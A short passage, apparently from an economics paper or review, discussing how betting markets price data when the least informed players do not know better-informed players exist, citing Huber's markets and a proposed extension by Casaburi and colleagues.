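The most important assumption is that players with only the public record do not know that better-informed players exist. In Huber's markets, everyone knew about the higher ranks, and the lowest rank's decision to trade was a mistake or a gamble. Here the lowest rank believes the game is even and has no reason to leave. If these players knew that someone had a longer record and could decline to bet, the unravelling argument would apply, because on average the seller's winnings come from them. Once they left, the seller and the buyer could exploit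 only each other, and the data would lose its value for betting. Casaburi and colleagues propose relaxing this assumption so that the least informed players can suspect that others know more. For now, their prices show what data is worth only in a market where the losers do not know that they are at a disadvantage.
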